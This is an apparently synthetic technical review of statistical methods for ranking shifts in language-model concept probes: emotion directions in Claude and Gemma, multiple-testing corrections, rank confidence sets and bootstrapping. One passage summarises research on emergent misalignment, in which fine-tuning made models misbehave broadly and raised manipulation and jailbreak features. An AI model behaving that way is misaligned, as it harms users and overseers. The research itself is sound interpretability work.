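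Groups of emotions are more informative than individual ones. Sofroniew and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the directions into ten families. The table, calculated from the published list, shows how many emotions in each family rose and their average shift.

| Family | Emotions | Number that rose | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate gratitude | 15 | 15 | +0.012 |
| Despair and shame | 32 | 22 | +0.012 |
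| Depleted disengagement | 15 | 11 | +0.008 |
| Peaceful contentment | 9 | 7 | +0.007 |
| Fear and overwhelm | 41 | 28 | +0.006 |
| Vigilant suspicion | 3 | 0 | −0.008 |
| Hostile anger | 25 | 3 | −0.010 |
| Exuberant joy | 20 | 1 | −0.016 |
| Competitive pride | 9 | 1 | −0.018 |
| Playful amusement | 2 | 0 | −0.026 |

Probe activations fell for 19 of the 20 emotions in the exuberant joy group, so a plausible error in any one probe's direction would not change the overall result. The result for hostile anger does not depend on any single probe either. But the 20 emotions provide much less evidence than 20 independent measurements would, because the algorithm grouped them by the similarity of their directions.

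The table supports only part of the researchers' summary. Exuberant joy is positive and intense, so its fall fits both lower valence and lower arousal. But every emotion in the gratitude family rose, including thankful, fulfilled and hopeful, and the family's mean rise matches that of despair and shame. A simple fall in valence would have lowered both joy and gratitude. Lower arousal fits better, since both positive and negative quiet emotions rose, but it doesn't explain why most of the fear family also rose. The list best fits the researchers' more specific description, that restrained and introspective emotions rose while outwardly expressive ones fell.

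Some of the model's replies fit this pattern. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the post-trained model said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Sofroniew and colleagues picked this example from prompts with large changes in activation, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

Independent errors in the probes distort the group pattern less than the order of individual emotions, but grouping doesn't reduce the effect of a confound that a whole group shares, such as a livelier style in all the stories about expressive emotions.

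### Replications of the geometry

Most replications test whether the emotion directions are arranged the same way in other models, without comparing a model before and after training. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 205,200 new stories to the same design and extracted directions from the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The main component of the directions explained 26.7% of their variance, versus about 27% in Claude. The emotions' positions along it correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

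The second component correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of arousal, about the same as in Claude. This result depended on using all 171 emotions and a late enough layer, so Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated. Claims based on the main components are therefore better supported for valence than for arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues had shown that text passages with high readings on a direction usually involved the matching emotion. Hollowell checked which single token had the highest reading on each of the 171 directions, using 25.1 million tokens from 47,274 documents, including web text and chatbot conversations. For 90 of the directions, the top token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the".

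| Type of top token | Share of the 171 directions |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 21.1% |
| Punctuation or symbol | 13.5% |
| Whitespace | 11.7% |
| Function word | 6.4% |

Hollowell then ran 200 random directions through the same procedure. Their top tokens belonged to these categories 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion directions in that comparison. The emotion directions therefore do better than random ones, but a large part of the problem comes from looking at extreme readings, whichever directions are used. The advantage is also less certain than it seems, because related directions often share a top token. Eight of the ten directions in one group of joyful emotions shared the same top token, a digit in a placeholder that replaced a person's name.

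The text around the digits usually suited the emotion, and the digits often appeared where the text described a named person's feelings. The model may gather information about an emotion at such positions. For every emotion, readings on its own stories were also at least one standard deviation above those on ordinary text, with a median difference of 2.1 standard deviations. The mean reading over a passage can therefore be useful even when the token with the highest reading is not.

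This matters for Claude's ranking because the ranking uses only readings at the colon before the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues had tested this position on eight prompts. Readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the mean readings on the reply that followed, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The colon thus seems to carry information about the coming reply. Averaging over several tokens of the reply would show whether the ranking depends on using the colon, but the base and post-trained models would then process different texts unless the researchers gave both the same reply.

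*Gemotions* used stories written by a Gemini model instead of Claude and again found that valence dominates the arrangement. Its second component separated hostile emotions from tranquil ones, which does not match arousal well. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a concurrent study, also found that emotion representations are organised by valence and arousal. Neither study directly tests whether brooding belongs at the top of Claude's list, because the shifts along the directions could be noisy or reflect some other change even if the arrangement of directions is right.

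*Gemotions* ranks emotions by their mean probe readings in one model, not by shifts in those readings. Nine of the top ten emotions were the same on samples from the Pile, a large text collection, and from LMSYS Chat, a set of chatbot conversations. Lonely, desperate and grief-stricken were second, third and fourth in both lists. Chatbot conversations are rarely about grief, so the agreement probably comes from an overlap between each probe's direction and the model's average activation, which is present whatever the text is about. This would be a second case in which lists from different texts agree because they use the same probes.

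### The replication that ranks shifts

Hollowell's later study does test a ranking of shifts, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. At each size, Hollowell took the 171 emotion directions from the tuned model, without removing the components of neutral text, and measured their mean cosine with each version's activations on 500 neutral dialogues. Each emotion's shift was the difference between the two means.

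Tuning barely changed the overall profile of readings across the 171 emotions. The correlation between the base and tuned readings was at least 0.9967 at every model size, largely because of the models' average activations. After Hollowell subtracted each model's average, the correlation was 0.833 at 2B and 0.954 at 27B, but −0.121 at 9B. Raw profiles can therefore agree closely even when there are large differences in how the readings vary with the text.

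The shifts themselves agreed much less across sizes.

| Models compared | Correlation between their shifts |
|---|---|
| 2B and 9B | 0.54 |
| 2B and 27B | 0.23 |
| 9B and 27B | 0.17 |

Even 0.54 is weaker evidence than it would usually be with 171 data points, because the directions overlap so much. Hollowell measured this overlap with the participation ratio, $P$, which counts how many dimensions effectively share the variance of the directions. For the six models it was 6.9 to 8.4. If two unrelated changes in activations had no preferred orientation, the correlation between their shifts would average zero, with a standard deviation of about

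$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{P}}\approx 0.35\text{ to }0.38 .$$

With 171 independent readings, the standard deviation would be only 0.08. Because the readings are not independent, the correlation of 0.54 is about 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and the other two are well within the range of chance. This calculation is approximate, since Hollowell computed the participation ratio from cleaned directions and the shifts from uncleaned ones. Claude's 0.90 is well above what unrelated changes would usually produce, as expected for a single model tested with two sets of prompts.

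In Gemma 27B, tuning lowered the probe activations for nostalgic, regretful, remorseful and guilty the most and raised those for resigned, docile, indifferent and nervous the most. Six of the ten emotions that fell most in Gemma rose in Claude, including reflective, which had Claude's third-largest rise. Seven of the ten that rose most in Gemma also rose in Claude. Hollowell describes the shifts in the two models as at most weakly related.

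These disagreements mean that a ranking from one model is a poor guide to the effects of post-training in general. They do not show that either list is wrong, because the two developers trained their models differently. Even within the Gemma family, Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one but trained the 27B model from scratch. The Claude and Gemma studies also used different prompts and token positions.

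Rankings also depend on the choice of layer. Sofroniew and colleagues found that shifts in early layers were largely independent of those in later ones. Hollowell split the layers of each Gemma model at the point that best separated early from late. Shifts from layers on the same side correlated at 0.53 to 0.65, while those from opposite sides correlated at −0.09 to 0.14. A researcher who picked an early layer instead of a late one would get a nearly unrelated ranking from the same directions, prompts and models.

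Hollowell also ranked the emotions without assuming fixed directions. This method estimates the directions separately in the base and tuned models, aligns the two main components, and measures how far each emotion moved in the plane they span. The rankings for 2B and 27B had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.23 for the activation shifts. Regretful, guilty and remorseful ranked high at every size. This could be a real effect of tuning, but every model processed the same stories, so an emotion with unusual stories could also rank high in each of them. New stories would help separate these explanations.

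### Larger sets and learned features

Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues used directions for a larger set of 512 concepts to steer and monitor models. Their study mainly evaluates how well the directions work for those purposes. It shows that a method can produce useful directions for hundreds of concepts, but it does not test rankings of concepts by how much their activations shift between two conditions.

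Sparse autoencoders allow much longer lists because they learn thousands or even millions of features from a model's activations without anyone choosing the concepts first. OpenAI used one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study why a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in general. The researchers applied the autoencoder to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on correct or incorrect advice. They ranked the features by how much their mean activation on a set of evaluation prompts had increased, then steered the model with top-ranked features to find out which ones affected misaligned behaviour.

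The ranking in this design only selects candidates, and a separate experiment tests them. If an irrelevant feature ranks near the top by chance, steering with it should have little effect on misalignment. A relevant feature that ranks too low is a bigger problem, since the researchers never test it. Fine-tuning on correct advice also provides a control, because a feature whose activation rises equally after correct and incorrect advice probably reflects fine-tuning in general.

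These rankings have a different source of noise from rankings of emotions. The features come from the autoencoder rather than from contrastive examples sampled for each concept, but most are rarely active, so their means depend on a few prompts. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of prompts, always at the same strength. With 500 prompts, it would be active on about five, and the standard error of its mean would be about 44% of the mean. For a feature active on half of the prompts, it would be about 4%.

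*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated this approach on several models. Depending on the model and layer, only 7% to 27% of the features had a non-zero shift, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. In Claude's emotion list, by contrast, the shifts are roughly normally distributed. A few very large shifts are easier to rank correctly if their errors are small, but a few prompts that activate rare features can also produce large apparent shifts.

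Similar kinds of features changed across the models. Features for jailbreak requests, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose, while those for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. This pattern was clearest in the middle layers, because features for the structure of the prompt dominated the early layers and features for the structure of the output dominated the later ones. The researchers used these categories to choose about 30 features per model for steering. Choosing only the largest shifts from an early layer might have selected mostly formatting features.

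## Testing many concepts at once

If a researcher tests 171 concepts at the 0.05 threshold and none of them has shifted, an average of 8.6 will look significant, because each test has a 5% chance of a false finding. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 99.98%. The top concept in such a list is typically 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it will almost always look significant without a correction. Corrections for multiple testing require stronger evidence for each concept, which keeps the number or the share of false findings low.

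### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 171 concepts, a p-value has to be below 0.05/171, or 0.00029, which requires a shift of about 3.6 standard errors. The chance of at least one false positive is never larger than the sum of the chances for each test, so the family-wise error rate is at most 171 × 0.00029, or 5%, however the concepts are correlated.

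Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee, and it finds every concept that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/171, the next with 0.05/170, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is larger than its threshold (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). All the concepts before that point count as findings.

To see why this works, suppose 100 of the 171 concepts have not shifted. There is at least a 95% chance that all 100 of their p-values are above 0.05/100. In that case, none of the 100 can pass, because at least 100 concepts remain in the list until one of them does, and the threshold is therefore at most 0.05/100. In a long list, the gain over Bonferroni is usually small, because the threshold doubles only after about half of the concepts have passed.

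Neither correction fixes p-values that leave out a source of error. In the earlier example of a weak concept with 100 pairs and 2,000 prompts, the usual standard error ignored most of the error in the direction, and 64% of tests gave a false positive. Using the Bonferroni threshold for 171 concepts would only lower that to about 39%.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate. Their procedure also starts by sorting the $K$ p-values, but it compares the $i$th smallest with $0.05\,i/K$. The researcher finds the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold and counts that concept and all those before it as findings. The table shows the results of applying both procedures to eight invented p-values.

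| Concept | P-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Envy | 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| Shame | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| Calm | 0.024 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| Pride | 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| Boredom | 0.160 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| Awe | 0.380 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| Hope | 0.740 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the first five concepts would be significant. Bonferroni leaves only guilt, and Holm leaves guilt and envy. Benjamini–Hochberg is easiest to apply by working up from the largest p-value. Hope, awe, boredom and pride are all above their thresholds. Calm is the first below its own, so it is significant along with every concept that has a smaller p-value, which are guilt, envy and shame. Shame is included even though its p-value of 0.020 is above its own threshold of 0.0188.

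This makes sense if we estimate the share of false findings at each possible cut-off. If none of the eight concepts had shifted, we would expect 8 × 0.024 = 0.19 of them to have a p-value of 0.024 or less. Four concepts do, so the estimated false share is at most 0.19/4, or 4.8%. If the list stopped at shame, the third concept, the estimate would be 8 × 0.020/3, or 5.3%. The procedure uses the longest list whose estimate is at most 5%. Researchers often report these estimates as adjusted p-values, as in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026). A concept's adjusted p-value is the lowest estimate at its own position in the list or any later one, so shame and calm both have an adjusted p-value of 0.048.

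### Which error rate to control

The family-wise error rate suits a study that draws conclusions about particular concepts. If a paper states that post-training raised a model's guilt, readers will treat that as a result in its own right, and if it is false, it doesn't help them that most of the other findings are true. The false discovery rate suits a search for candidates. When OpenAI's researchers ranked learned features and then steered with the top ones, a few false candidates would only have wasted some experiments. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict and can add many findings. In Hemerik's example of 279 p-values from property sales, Holm gives 36 findings and Benjamini–Hochberg gives 58.

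A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over repeated studies, so it allows up to a 10% chance that at least half of the findings in a given study are false. With correlated probes, most studies may have no false findings and a few may have dozens.

The guarantee also covers only the complete list of findings. If a researcher picks out the ten emotions that fit a story, it doesn't limit the share of false findings among those ten. Hemerik describes a method that allows such choices. It gives a lower bound on the number of real effects in every possible subset of hypotheses, and all these bounds hold at once with 95% probability. In a dataset on riboflavin production with 4,088 p-values, a related method that controls the family-wise error rate found 54 effects. The bounds showed that at least 90 of the 100 smallest p-values came from real effects, but not which ones. For a concept ranking,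 this could support a statement such as "at least 15 of these 20 joyful emotions fell".

### Correlated probes

Bonferroni and Holm work under any correlation, but Benjamini–Hochberg does not. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that Benjamini–Hochberg works when the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. For one-sided tests with normally distributed errors, it works if no unshifted concept is negatively correlated with any other.

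Concept probes will rarely meet this condition. Noise in the evaluation prompts that raises the reading for joy tends to lower the reading for grief. In a set like Sofroniew and colleagues', where the directions sum to zero before scaling, some pairs must point partly against each other.

Most rankings use two-sided tests, since a concept's activation may rise or fall. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that Benjamini–Hochberg controlled the false discovery rate in such tests under any correlation, if the errors were normal. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample, found by the language model GPT-5.6 Pro. In it, 96% of the hypotheses are true nulls, and a shared source of noise moves the nulls in one direction and the real effects in the other. With a target of 1%, the false discovery rate is above 1.04%.

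The worst-case excess may be larger than the table shows, because the table uses lower bounds from *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026).

| Target rate | Worst case for two-sided tests, at least | Worst case for one-sided tests, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 15.2% |

These figures come from correlations designed to make the procedure perform badly. *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (2025) notes that the procedure has usually performed well in simulations with correlated two-sided tests. For a list of concepts, a false discovery rate of 6% instead of 5% matters much less than a standard error that is several times too small.

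Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that works under any dependence between the tests. It divides the target rate by $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1K$. For 171 concepts this sum is about 5.7, so the researcher runs the ordinary procedure at 0.9% instead of 5%. In the list of eight, only guilt would remain. With five or fewer findings among 171 concepts, this version's cut-off is stricter than Bonferroni's. Holm's procedure is therefore the better choice if only a few concepts have shifted, because it finds at least as many of them and gives a stronger guarantee.

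### A permutation test on the largest shift

A researcher can use the correlations in the data instead of allowing for the worst possible correlations. The maxT method, which Hemerik describes, does this by comparing each concept's shift with the largest shift that chance produces anywhere in the list.

For a ranking, the method can use the change in each concept's reading on each evaluation prompt. If training had no effect on these readings and their changes scatter symmetrically around zero, a change and its opposite are equally likely. The researcher picks a random sign for each prompt and multiplies all 171 changes on that prompt by it, then recomputes each concept's mean change, divides it by its standard error, and records the largest absolute value. After doing this 999 times, the researcher adds the largest absolute value from the real data to the list of maxima. A concept counts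 as shifted if its absolute value in the real data is above the 95th percentile of these 1,000 maxima. To find more concepts, the researcher can remove those that passed and repeat the procedure with the rest.

Every concept gets the same sign on a given prompt, so guilt and envy still rise and fall together in the flipped data. Prompts that share a template should also share a sign, because their changes are not independent.

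The gain from maxT depends on how correlated the concepts are. If every pair of the 171 concepts had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would fall from about 3.6 standard errors to 3.4. The gain is larger in Hemerik's riboflavin example, where maxT yields 74 findings and Holm yields 53.

Testing the maximum also needs fewer random draws than separate tests, because it compares every concept with a single distribution. With $N$ draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(N+1)$. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of deleting a direction from a model's activations, compares its results with 500 random directions. This gives a minimum p-value of about 0.002, which is low enough for Holm's procedure with the study's eight main tests. With 171 concepts, Holm's procedure would need at least 3,419 draws before any result could pass.

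### Layers, token positions and prompt sets

The number of tests includes every analysis that could have supplied the published list. If a researcher ranks 171 concepts using ten layers, three token positions and two sets of prompts, that makes 60 rankings and 10,260 tests. About 513 of those tests would be significant by chance at the 0.05 threshold. Even if the researcher corrects for the 171 concepts within each ranking, each ranking still has up to a 5% chance of containing a false finding. If the 60 rankings were independent, the chance of a false finding in at least one would be up to about 95%. A researcher who publishes the ranking with the clearest results is likely to choose one that contains a false finding.

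In practice the chance is lower because neighbouring layers give similar readings. The maxT method can account for this by using the same random signs for all 60 rankings and recording the largest of all 10,260 values. Alternatively, the researcher can use one dataset to choose the layer, position and prompts, and another to test the concepts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows what can happen without a correction for multiple tests. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which the standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that appeared to respond to photographs of people in social situations. For the AI version, the researchers gave 300 film reviews to a BERT language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, and correlated the main components of each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Several combinations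 of layer and component were significant at 0.05. The researchers do not expect those correlations to survive a correction. A probe trained on the same random model also classified the reviews with some success. A correction does not address that result, because a random network still passes on information about the words in its input.

A study can correct for multiple testing separately within each family of tests. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* treats 252 comparisons as its main family and corrects separately for other questions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which compares the internal representations of different models, corrects separately for each measure of similarity and each setting. This is reasonable if the researchers declare the families in advance and report all of them, but it doesn't protect against false positives if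 they choose the most favourable family afterwards.

### Which null distribution

A p-value compares the observed shift with a null distribution, and researchers can build that distribution in several ways. Each tests a different hypothesis.

| Null distribution | Hypothesis tested | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Activations moved no further along this direction than along an arbitrary one | Confounds, and direction error that follows common variation in text |
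| Directions refitted on shuffled concept labels | The shift is no larger than meaningless labels on the same texts would give | Confounds, and noise from the evaluation prompts |
| Shuffled condition labels | The two models give the same readings on average | Confounds, and all error in the direction |
| Unrelated control concepts | The concept moved no more than others built in the same way | Confounds specific to the concept |

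**Random directions** are easy to generate, but a test against them is usually too easy to pass. In 4,000 dimensions, a random direction typically picks up only about 1.6% of the length of the activation change. Real probes can pick up far more. In the earlier example, the weak concept's pairs differed by chance in formality, so its unit-length probe would pass the test about 80% of the time even if the concept had no true shift. Random directions drawn to match how activations vary across texts make a stricter comparison. A researcher can also randomly rotate the activation change while keeping the concept directions fixed, which preserves the overlaps between concepts.

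**Shuffled concept labels** account for the error that the usual standard error leaves out. For each contrastive pair, the researcher randomly picks which text counts as showing the concept. Refitting the direction on these labels gives a probe that uses the same text pairs and has the same tendency to absorb formality, but the texts labeled as showing the concept no longer differ systematically from the others.

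For a difference of means and raw dot products, the spread of the shuffled shifts can be estimated without shuffling. It is approximately the standard deviation of the single-pair readings $d_i\cdot\hat\Delta$ divided by $\sqrt n$, where $d_i$ is the activation difference of pair $i$ and $\hat\Delta$ is the measured mean change. In the example with 100 pairs and 2,000 prompts, this is about 0.036, compared with 0.009 for the usual standard error. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.037, close to the true value of 0.036. Using this as the standard error lowers the false positive rate from 64% to about 5%. With unit-length directions, the shuffled null is too wide for strong concepts, because a direction fitted on meaningless labels consists entirely of noise.

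**Shuffling the condition labels** gives the sign-flipping test described above, which randomly swaps each prompt's "before" and "after" readings. This test accounts well for noise from the prompts, but it keeps the estimated directions fixed. Any general effect of training can also make the result significant, whatever the concept.

**Unrelated control concepts** come closest to showing whether post-training shifted a concept more than it shifted concepts it should not have affected. The researcher writes examples for controls such as xylophones or tiled floors, using the same prompts and the same number of pairs. If post-training moved activations towards a style that all of the generated stories share, the controls will shift too. But the controls must be about as hard to estimate as the concepts under study. Xylophones probably have a more distinctive vocabulary than envy, so their directions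 may contain less noise. With 50 controls, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.02, so the comparison is more useful for judging the size of a shift than for a test corrected for multiple comparisons.

None of these nulls reveals a confound specific to one concept. If brooding characters always get longer sentences, shuffling the labels removes that difference and the controls lack it, so the real probe stands out because of sentence length. Detecting this requires a second set of examples without the confound.

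### TCAV's significance test

Interpretability researchers have tested concepts against chance since at least the first TCAV paper, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues noted there that even a random set of images gives a concept vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, they typically trained 500 per concept, each with a different batch of random reference images, and computed a TCAV score from each. They then compared the scores with 0.5, the value expected if the concept had no consistent influence, using a two-sided t-test with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses. They published only results that passed.

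More runs make the test more likely to accept a random set of images as a meaningful concept. All 500 vectors share the same concept images, so even if those images were chosen at random, the scores could be consistently above 0.5. The researcher also chooses the number of runs. If the scores had a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 runs would put the mean 4.5 standard errors above 0.5 without adding any information about the concept. The correction for two hypotheses is also small for a study that covered colours, textures, objects, gender and race in several layers of two networks.

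The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* describes a later form of the test. This version compares the concept's scores with scores from random concepts, which use random images in place of the concept images. The chapter recommends at least ten runs and a correction for the number of concepts. Random concepts are a better standard than a fixed value of 0.5, but the test still uses the same images of the real concept in every run. A stricter test would compute an average score for each of many random concepts and check where the real concept's average falls among them.

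### Knockoffs for learned features

Multiple testing is a bigger problem for sparse autoencoders, which have thousands of features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used model-X knockoffs to find features related to sentiment in film reviews while controlling the false discovery rate.

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but the researcher generates it without looking at the sentiment labels. If a feature has no connection with sentiment beyond what the other features already provide, a model that predicts sentiment should have no reason to prefer the original to its copy. Enkhbayar fitted a logistic regression to the features and their knockoffs together, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Each feature's score is the absolute weight of the original minus the absolute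 weight of its knockoff:

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j| .$$

For an irrelevant feature, this score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with scores of $-t$ or less therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have scores of $t$ or more. The method selects all features with scores of at least $t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le 0.1 .$$

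The experiment used 4,096 sentences and one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. From the autoencoder's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. The cut-off was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or below.

The guarantee of at most 10% false discoveries depends on knowing the joint distribution of the features, which Hemerik calls a big assumption. Enkhbayar approximated it with a normal distribution whose covariance came from the same 4,096 sentences, but sparse features are far from normally distributed. One selected feature was active on only 5.2% of sentences and zero on the rest, while a normally distributed copy would almost never be exactly zero. A regression could tell such a copy from the original even if neither had anything to do with sentiment, so the real false discovery rate may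 be above or below 10%.

Some of the paper's conclusions also go beyond the method. It describes the 75% of features that were not selected as noise or spurious correlations, but knockoffs limit only false selections, and a relevant feature can go unselected because other features carry the same information. Features with negative scores need not be misleading, since about half of the irrelevant features should score zero or below. The selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rest, but selecting by score guarantees some gap. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training sentences. Knockoffs are random and the study used only one seed, so it is unknown how many of the 129 features a second run would select.

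The method could be applied to concept probes, whose readings are probably closer to normally distributed than sparse features are, by using the readings to predict which model produced them. A concept such as guilt would count only if its reading improved the prediction when the readings for envy, shame and the other concepts were already known. This would prevent one broad change from being reported as twenty findings, but with near-synonyms such as afraid and scared, each could make the other look unnecessary.

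### What significance leaves open

With enough prompts, nearly every concept will show a statistically significant shift, even after correction for multiple comparisons. This is because a shift is exactly zero only if the activation change is perpendicular to the concept's direction, which hardly ever happens with real vectors.

In Claude's list of 171 emotions, the number of significant shifts would grow with the number of prompts. The standard error estimated earlier from the correlation of 0.90 was about 0.0035 per emotion, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.015. If the shifts are normally distributed, about 68 emotions would pass the Bonferroni threshold. With 100 times as many prompts, about 159 would pass, even though the model and its true shifts would be the same. The false discovery rate would then also be uninformative, because almost no emotion would have a true shift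 of exactly zero.

It is more useful to test whether a shift is larger than some margin that matters, such as 0.005. Hemerik explains that a null hypothesis can cover a range of values instead of a single point. Researchers can also use the margin to show that a concept barely moved, by rejecting both a rise of 0.005 or more and a fall of 0.005 or more. A non-significant result in an ordinary test does not show this, since the data may just have been too noisy to detect a shift. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results.

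Two emotions can both be far above the margin and still be too close to rank. Ordering all 171 emotions involves 14,535 pairwise comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for that many requires a difference of about 4.6 standard errors. If the standard error of a difference in Claude's list is 0.005, as estimated earlier, two emotions would have to differ by about 0.023. Brooding, in first place, is only 0.016 above unhappy, in tenth, so it is not clearly above any other emotion in the top ten, although it is clearly above zero.

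## How certain is a rank, and how large is the top shift?

The 171 emotions form 14,535 pairs, and many of these can lack a clear order even when most of the individual shifts are highly significant. The undecided pairs determine how far each emotion could move up or down the ranking.

### From pairwise differences to rank confidence sets

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn such comparisons into a confidence set for a rank. The researcher computes an interval for the difference between each pair of shifts, making the intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, every one contains its true difference. If an interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the order of that pair is clear. If $b$ concepts in a list of $K$ are clearly above a given concept and $w$ are clearly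 below it, the confidence set for its rank runs from $b+1$ to $K-w$.

Suppose we rank five concepts whose errors are independent, and awe has a noisy probe.

| Concept | Shift | Standard error | Clearly above it | Clearly below it | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 1–2 |
| Shame | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2–4 |
| Envy | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2–4 |
| Awe | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1–5 |
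| Calm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |

Five concepts make ten pairs, so a Bonferroni correction requires a difference of 2.81 standard errors. The difference between two precise probes has a standard error of 0.28, so their shifts have to be at least 0.79 apart. Guilt is just far enough above shame, at 0.9. A difference that involves awe has a standard error of 0.82 and has to reach 2.3, so awe could hold any rank. Guilt's rank is therefore less certain too, because guilt is clearly above the other three concepts but may be below awe.

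The same sets show which concepts could be in the top two. Only calm is ruled out, because three concepts are clearly above it. The other four concepts include the true top two with at least 95% probability.

Bonferroni intervals are wider than necessary. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package that simulates the errors of all the estimates together. As in the maxT method, the package takes its threshold from the largest standardised difference in each simulation. If the errors in the estimates for guilt and shame rise and fall together, a smaller gap is enough to order them. A stepwise version repeats the calculation with a lower threshold for the pairs not yet ordered.

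In Claude's list, the shifts of two emotions have to differ by about 0.023 for their order to be clear. If the shifts are roughly normally distributed, brooding could hold any rank from 1 to somewhere in the low twenties. An emotion in the middle of the list could hold any rank from about 11 to 161. About half of the 171 emotions could belong in the top ten, because an emotion is ruled out only if at least ten others are clearly above it.

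These sets are wide partly because they cover all 171 ranks at once. A researcher who had decided to ask about brooding before seeing the data would need only the 170 comparisons involving it, and its set would run from rank 1 to about rank 13. A researcher who asks about brooding because it ranked first has to use the wider set.

Rankings of other things vary just as much in how informative they are. Mogstad and colleagues ranked the 50 most populous US commuting zones by the adult incomes of children from poorer families. San Francisco came first, with possible ranks from 1 to 4. Seattle came first on a second measure, which was based on families who had moved and had much larger standard errors. Seattle's possible ranks ran from 1 to 44, and none of the 50 zones could be ruled out of the top five. In a ranking of 397 small areas in and around Seattle, even the area with the lowest estimate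 could have been in the true top four.

### A bootstrap that redraws pairs and prompts

Rank confidence sets need standard errors that include the error in the directions. A bootstrap can provide them. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population, draws new samples from it with replacement, and repeats the whole analysis on each one. For a concept ranking, one repetition has four steps:

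1. For each concept, draw $n$ contrastive pairs with replacement from its $n$ pairs. If several pairs share a topic, draw whole topics. If all concepts share the same neutral texts, draw those once for all concepts.
2. Recompute every direction from the redrawn pairs, including any scaling or removal of components.
3. Draw $m$ evaluation prompts with replacement, using the same draw for every concept and for both conditions.
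4. Compute all the shifts and sort the list.

A thousand repetitions are cheap, because the researcher can store the activations and never has to run the model again.

A bootstrap that redraws only the prompts would reproduce the usual standard error, which was 0.009 for the weak concept with 100 pairs and 2,000 prompts. Redrawing both the pairs and the prompts would give about 0.038 for raw dot products, close to the true value of 0.036. With only 200 prompts, redrawing both would give 0.057 when the true value is 0.045, because it adds new noise to estimates that are already noisy. The bootstrap is therefore somewhat too cautious in small samples.

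With unit-length directions, the extra noise also makes the shifts smaller. The weak concept's redrawn direction has a cosine of about 0.74 with the original, so its shift is about a quarter smaller on average, compared with a tenth for the strong concept. Weak concepts therefore move towards the middle of the redrawn lists.

From this analysis, researchers can report the range of ranks that each concept holds in the middle 95% of repetitions. They can also report how often each concept stays in the top ten, which shows whether the cut-off separates concepts with different shifts or divides a group whose shifts are nearly equal.

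The third is the rank correlation between independent halves, which needs a separate calculation. The researcher splits both the pairs and the prompts into halves, makes a complete ranking from each half, correlates the two rankings, and averages the result over many random splits. By the Spearman–Brown correction, a correlation of 0.6 between the halves implies a reliability of about 0.75 for the full list. This correlation would be about zero if the directions were pure noise, unlike the correlation of 0.90 for Claude's list. However, a confound shared by all the pairs would still make the two halves agree.

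### Why the bootstrap misleads near ties

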